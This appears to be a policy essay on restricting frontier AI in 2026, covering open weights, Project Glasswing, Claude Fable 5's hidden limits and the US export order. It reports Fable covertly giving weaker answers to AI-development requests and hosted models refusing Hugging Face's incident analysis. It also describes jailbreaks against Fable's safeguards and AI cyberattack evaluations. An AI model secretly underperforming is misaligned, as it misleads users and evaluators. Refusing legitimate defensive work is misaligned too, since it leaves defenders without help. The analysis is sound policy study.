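NTIA warned in 2024 that the risks would persist whatever the US did if other countries let developers publish similar models. A US ban on publishing weights now faces that problem. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. A ban would remove Ergo and leave attackers with the better Chinese model. It would reduce their capability only if it stopped an American company from publishing a model stronger than the best Chinese release.

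If the US banned Americans from using Chinese models, banks and hospitals would obey, but criminals could keep their copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large data centres may be one such chokepoint. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes them easier for the authorities to reach than small models on private machines.

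US policy on open-weight models has been cautious. In August 2026 the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says officials had also considered targeted bans. Many technology companies, most with a business interest in open models, signed a letter against regulating open weights. OpenAI signed too, although the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on their cheaper Chinese competitors. The commercial motives on both sides are reasons to want independent evidence, though they don't settle whether either side's argument is right.

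Restriction can also leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first sent the attack records to leading hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

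Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the attack data or stolen passwords had to leave the company's systems.

The five senators cited this case in their letter and warned that unpredictable American restrictions encourage customers to adopt Chinese models. Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could have solved the refusal problem by verifying investigators in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, but this would not have kept the sensitive data in-house. Open weights make that possible, and hosted access cannot easily match this benefit.

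### Filtered training data and staged release

A less restrictive measure is to publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text. Safeguards added after the main training were less than a tenth as resistant.

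This is the best experimental evidence against the premise that only secrecy can prevent misuse, but the attack used fairly little computing. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single top-end AI chip could do that in less than a day. A determined group could use much more computing, although it would also have to collect the text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. A much larger model might also infer some of the missing information from legitimate biology.

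Filtering seems less promising for hacking, because the knowledge needed to find a flaw also helps programmers fix it. Developers could instead leave out training that specifically improves hacking. Z.ai's model card describes GLM-5.3's cyber ability as "emergent", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise. With less of that practice, the model might have been safer to publish but less useful to defenders.

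Staged release gives defenders access first and the public later. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source software for bugs, and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws. Z.ai planned to strengthen the model's safeguards during the delay, but users could remove those after release. The lasting benefit would come from repairs to other people's software, and at the earlier rate of a tenth per month, two weeks would be enough to fix only about 5% of dangerous flaws.

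A rule could make the length of the delay depend on test results. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes outside audits and the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and standard tests for those that match it. Combining this with OpenAI's method of attacking a model before release would restrict dangerous models without closing the rest. Sorting the models would be hard, because regulators would have to decide in advance which test results counted. GLM-5.3, for example, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into attacks.

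## Claude Mythos Preview and access by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic let only organisations it chose use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. This went further than keeping the model's weights private, because it also restricted hosted access. Two months later Anthropic released a similar model to everyone, with safeguards, so the restriction can be compared with a milder measure.

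### Anthropic's reasons and its choice of users

Anthropic gave its reasons on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other AI developers to build similar models soon, perhaps with fewer precautions, and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs.

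The company's security researchers made a fuller argument the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They compared such models with fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding random input to other software. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but they also became a standard defensive tool. The researchers expected AI to follow the same course, with attackers possibly ahead for a while. This argument supports giving defenders a temporary head start, and its strength depends on how much they can repair before other developers catch up.

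Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered these users up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but Anthropic described no application process for anyone else.

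Later in April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access, for a total of about 120. White House officials objected on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was already using it, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

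On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications providers among them. Each had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The programme's roughly 200 organisations were at most a thousandth of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

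### How dangerous the model was

The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about its abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

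The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against strong defences. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A later version passed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, and Mythos Preview exceeded even the faster trend.

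By December OpenAI's models had gone much further. AISI had spent five months building a better-protected network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

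AISI ran this test with the models' safeguards switched off and no security team responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

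The evidence therefore supports the harm premise well for weakly defended networks in April and for a wider range of targets by December. There is less evidence about how much harm Mythos Preview would have added beyond what public models already made possible. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (13 April 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" but agreed that the danger was real. He reported that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. One reader replied that Aisle had told those models where to look, and that the models often reported flaws in code that had none.

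Schneier also noted that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack. Mythos Preview stood out at the harder task. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Carlini and colleagues got two working attacks from Anthropic's previous best model in several hundred attempts, and 181 from Mythos Preview. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore limited the public's ability to build attacks more than its ability to find flaws.

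The programmer Simon Willison defended the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but thought the caution was warranted because maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had recently said that AI-written security reports had changed from junk to real findings. He also traced a recent fix in the OpenBSD operating system to code about 27 years old, which matched Anthropic's account.

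Willison concluded that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". That is a good argument that the restriction helped. To show that it was necessary, as his title suggests, he would also have to show that a public version with strong safeguards could not have given those teams the same extra time.

### What the head start achieved

Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could fix them. An initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. It gave the most detail about the open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned itself:

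| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Anthropic had sent some of the 530 reports without the checks, at the maintainers' request. It expected more repairs soon, since its disclosure policy gives maintainers 90 days, and said it had probably missed some repairs that nobody had announced. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that the company expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

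The backlog of unfixed findings kept growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 9 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Even if nine in ten of the ledger's findings were false or trivial, 217 fixes would cover less than 6% of the rest. That pace is far slower than in the earlier example of a head start, where a tenth of the remaining flaws were fixed each month.

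*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 as the total number of fixes for the whole project. That is too low, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Large organisations with paid engineers benefited quickly, while volunteers mostly received a longer list of problems. Giving volunteers a longer head start would achieve little without more people to check and repair the code.

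Anthropic reported that customers had also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies repairing their own code, which suggests that who repairs flaws can matter more than which model finds them.

The restriction also failed early. A small group gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report described by The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. The breach was less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic could still cut off the intruders. But if enthusiasts could get in, Anthropic could hardly be confident of keeping out a hostile intelligence service.

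On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already caught up. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April. In August OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above the "High" rating it had given earlier models.

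It is too early to judge the part of the forecast about "many" companies, since the 6-to-12-month period began only on 2 December. OpenAI released its models with safeguards. Open-weight models matter more here because their safeguards can be removed. In July, AISI found that they lagged 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027. The restriction therefore gave defenders only weeks before a second company had the same ability, but probably longer before criminals could run an equivalent model without supervision.

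### Computing power and the choice of partners

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, speculated that Anthropic limited the release because it had less computing power than its competitors and could not serve many users. Some later evidence is consistent with this explanation. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while its June successors cost $10 and $50. Even then, Anthropic planned to remove the public version from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed.

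But a company short of computing power can raise prices or make customers wait, without vetting them. A shortage could explain why Anthropic admitted so few users, but not why it chose those that maintain critical software. Both motives may have played a part, and so may publicity, since Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing around the beginning of June. AISI's tests provide independent evidence of the danger, but outsiders have had no comparable way to check how Anthropic chose its users.

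The choice had commercial consequences, because the partners could use Mythos Preview and smaller competitors could not. It was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic reported that it had the highest scores of any model on several programming tests. Starting with the biggest companies makes sense for safety, since repairing a product that a billion people use protects more people than repairing an obscure one, but the same reasoning will nearly always favour the companies that are already largest.

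Anthropic's announcements in April and June did not explain how it ranked candidates or offer rejected ones an appeal, though in April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work. In October it opened three tiers of access, and qualifying security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. This largely resolves the complaint about invitations, but an appeal to anyone other than Anthropic would still require the independent body.

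### Hidden limits on rival researchers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June. The system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, disclosed a restriction that Anthropic did not intend users to notice. If a request seemed to be about developing frontier AI, such as building systems to train large models, Fable would still answer, but less effectively.

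*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden limits on answers would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic reasoned that recent models can speed up AI development, and that its terms already banned people from using Claude to build competing models. Enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. This is a reason to limit the answers, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to hide the limits.

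Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their criticisms in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hamper people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible, but not to remove them.

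The reversal leaves little support for keeping the limits secret in this case. Fable already notified users when it diverted a request about hacking or biology, even though criminals had at least as much reason to try to get around those limits. Secret limits also mislead honest users. A researcher measuring Fable's skill at AI development would have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do.

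Jeremy Howard, whose 2023 case for open weights appears above, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering other people's. Making the limits visible does not answer this objection. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, the danger also exists inside Anthropic, and the company had a commercial interest in seeing it only elsewhere. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that Anthropic's deeper mistake was to assume that the decision was its to make. Konwinski accepts that powerful AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks more independent researchers at the frontier would help find mistakes.

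### The same model in two versions

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and offered it at first to Project Glasswing's users. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened its requests and sent some to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: those about hacking, those about most biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model. Anthropic said this rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping records of all use of both models for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests.

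In early tests of the safeguards, outsiders seeking a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of getting past the safeguards. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

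OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A hosted service can close the account before the twentieth attempt if it notices the first few.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in less than three months. As late as 2 June, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. Seven days later it called its own robust enough for general release. Months of work may have just produced adequate safeguards, but Anthropic had published no standard that outsiders could use to tell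 when they were ready.

Fable's release shows that Anthropic no longer considered full restriction necessary by June. Whether it was necessary in April is less clear. Anthropic already used classifiers on earlier models, and it deliberately made Fable's crude, blocking many harmless requests to be safe. Similarly crude classifiers might have let the public use Mythos Preview for ordinary programming in April, while selected defenders used the unrestricted version. Anthropic has not published a test of that option. If the classifiers available in April were easy to defeat, a short period of full restriction was justified.

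The two-version system hinders defenders outside the programme. In July, for example, hosted models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyse records of an attack on its network. Anthropic has kept the system, even after a US government order in June interrupted access to both versions. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

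## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 the US government restricted two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, against the company's wishes. The restriction lasted 18 days, and the order gave no specific reason for it.

### From launch to shutdown and back

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government several times that it would release Fable on 9 June, and that officials did not object. But relations were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of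 ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that got around some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

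The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have wanted the shutdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company would have to withdraw the model, Lutnick answered, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

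On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three promises by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

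### Whether using a model is an export

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The government had already used the method to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out. Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

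- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation on military intelligence allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the department had never used the first of these powers against a commercially available AI model. One reason is that users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering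 a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them object code, the version a computer runs, does not, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls its authority plausible because controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But he thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards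 were inadequate.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is not impartial.

### Two accounts of the danger

The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, the White House adviser. He said that a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" usable, that Amodei refused to fix it, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

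Anthropic had already given its account on 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in further tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

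Anthropic was judging its own product, but an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed. She said Fable had done the kind of work defenders need from AI. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the order, though Moussouris is the only outsider known to have read the report.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are good evidence that models of this class can cause serious harm. But the order against Fable was justified only if the jailbreak gave the public new abilities, and the published evidence suggests it did not. Defenders of the order answer that a jailbreak of such a model is alarming even if it has not yet caused harm.

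That is a fair reply, because Anthropic's published comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and a stronger model might do better on harder targets. To find out, thezvi proposes a simple test. Testers would choose unpatched software that Mythos could attack and weaker models could not, then see whether someone using the jailbreak on Fable did better than someone using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8.

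### A poor fit between nationality and the threat

Officials never said publicly which harm the ban on foreigners was meant to prevent. It suits some possible harms better than others:

| Feared harm | What a ban on foreign nationals would do |
|---|---|
| Criminals use the jailbreak to attack computers | Stop foreign criminals who obey nationality checks or fail them, but not American ones |
| Chinese or Russian spies use the models | Add a check on users outside those countries, at the cost of excluding every ally |
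| A foreign company copies a model through its answers | Make this harder, unless the company uses American accounts |

The second harm matches the regulation that Lutnick cited, and there is some evidence that officials had it in mind. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and already lacked many of the safeguards that the jailbreak evaded. But Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order, and according to thezvi, The Verge traced the story to a brief incident weeks earlier.

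Even if espionage was the main worry, milder measures were available. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China. Some weeks before the order, the government asked it to cut off a telecommunications company, and it did so quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic. A rule limited to particular countries or customers would have matched the regulation better than one that excluded Britain. The White House refused Britain's request for an exemption. The ban also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

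Shutting down both models for everyone stopped people from using the jailbreak, but they could still get the same results elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. That would be a good reason to treat Mythos 5 differently, but for Fable the relevant comparison was between what the public could get from it with the jailbreak and what GPT-5.5 would do when asked. A similar inconsistency counted against the British Treasury in the Bank Mellat case.

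### What the new classifier shows

Anthropic ended the dispute by training another classifier to screen requests to Fable. It blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it blocks more harmless programming work than before.

This classifier did not exist on 12 June, so the government could not have chosen it instead of the order. But Fable had already launched with classifiers, and Anthropic could have set them to block more requests while it trained a better one. Anthropic could also have paused Fable for a few days and left Mythos 5 with the companies repairing critical software. Either option would have been less restrictive than an indefinite ban on both models.

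Accounts differ on whether Anthropic would have done either without compulsion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have been issued if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is true, officials made a milder request first and Anthropic refused it, which is the best evidence that some kind of compulsion was needed. But nobody can train and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so by the afternoon a demand to "fix or remove" Fable was in practice a demand to remove it. An order to pause only Fable until the two sides had tested the jailbreak would have dealt with a refusal just as well.

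Pressure probably produced the classifier sooner, but it is much less clear that the classifier made anyone safer, because an attacker can take a blocked request to another model. Anthropic also says researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the new classifier may have done more to settle a political dispute than to remove a danger.

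### The case for acting first

The government's best argument is that one person can post a working jailbreak online and thousands can use it within hours, while writing an ordinary regulation takes months. Officials may also have known things they could not publish, such as which foreign agencies were trying to use the models. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that frontier AI is the kind of dual-use capability they were made for.

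Wrongly withdrawing the model would also have been easier to undo than wrongly leaving it available. Customers can get a model back after a few days, but nobody can undo an attack on a bank or a hospital. If such an attack would do a thousand times as much damage as withdrawing Fable for a weekend, withdrawal would be worthwhile even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing one. A cautious official who had been warned by a company that knew the model well could reasonably have believed, on the evening of 12 June, that the chance was at least that high.

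The argument for withdrawal weakens each day, because officials have more time to check the warning. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, yet the approved organisations waited two weeks to regain Mythos 5, and each day without it delayed defenders' repairs. The calculation also assumes that only withdrawal could provide the benefit, but temporarily pausing Fable 5 alone would have gained the same amount of time with less harm.

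The government had good reason not to publish details of a working jailbreak, since they would help attackers, but it had less reason to withhold them from Anthropic, which had to repair the model. Anthropic later showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, so secrecy did not prevent an outside expert from checking at least the technical findings.

### Congress asks for standards

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter released by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had sought a voluntary pause first. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government lists an emerging technology.

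Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order had no interagency review and did not need one. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, a job he said belonged to CAISI. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI praised the original safeguards, though strong safeguards can still have a gap. The government has published no evaluation that would resolve the conflict.

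The hearing was also relevant to the premise that whoever holds control can be trusted with it, since the department was deciding whether a company could sell its main product. Months earlier, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. Nobody has shown that the order was a punishment, but because it came in a private letter with no stated standard, outsiders have little way to tell whether it was a punishment or a precaution.

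Five Democratic senators pressed the point on 3 August, in the letter released by Senator Schiff's office. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, and agreed that it must be able to act quickly. Their nine questions asked for, among other things:

- the standards for deciding that a model is too dangerous, and for distinguishing an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
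- the legal authority for such restrictions, especially on foreigners inside the United States
- the notice a company would receive, its chance to submit technical evidence, and its right to reconsideration or appeal
- the legal basis for changes to a model that officials request while threatening a penalty, which describes the circumstances in which Anthropic built its new classifier

The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. A business that might lose an American model overnight has a reason to choose one that Washington cannot switch off. As evidence, the senators cited a Chinese AI company on the US trade blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the June order. The security expert Alex Stamos, who wrote the open letter against the order, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers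 and setting up open-weight models.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and a customer who signs a backup contract has not switched suppliers, so this evidence does not show how many customers left. Many did not need to look abroad, since GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A customer who fears losing one model can keep a second American one in reserve. Foreign suppliers gain more if customers fear that the US government will restrict all the leading American models, though an American model with open weights would also protect against that. The senators' argument is therefore stronger as an objection to unpredictable restrictions than to restriction itself, and a published rule with a right of appeal would address much of it.

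They asked for an answer within 30 days and offered to receive secret material in a classified annex. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published a reply. Kessler had told the House in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not use the voluntary review set up by Executive Order 14409.

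## The unpublished US rules for reviewing frontier models

The voluntary review that Kessler mentioned is a White House programme for examining the most capable AI models before release. President Trump ordered it ten days before the action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government has shown the programme's rules to some AI companies but not to the public, so the programme is a test of the secrecy premise, the claim that outside scrutiny would defeat a measure's purpose.

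### What the order says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The short, public order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it, in consultation with other officials, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order sets no benchmark for any other danger, so as written it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

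Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before release to the partners, and the order does not limit how long the public must wait after that.

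Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without support from a statute. But the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, including export controls, so a company may refuse the review and still need a licence under another law.

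The order does not require officials to publish the framework, report to Congress or hear appeals.

### How officials have applied it

The government began to influence releases before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's analysis for the Center for American Progress, reports that the company said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

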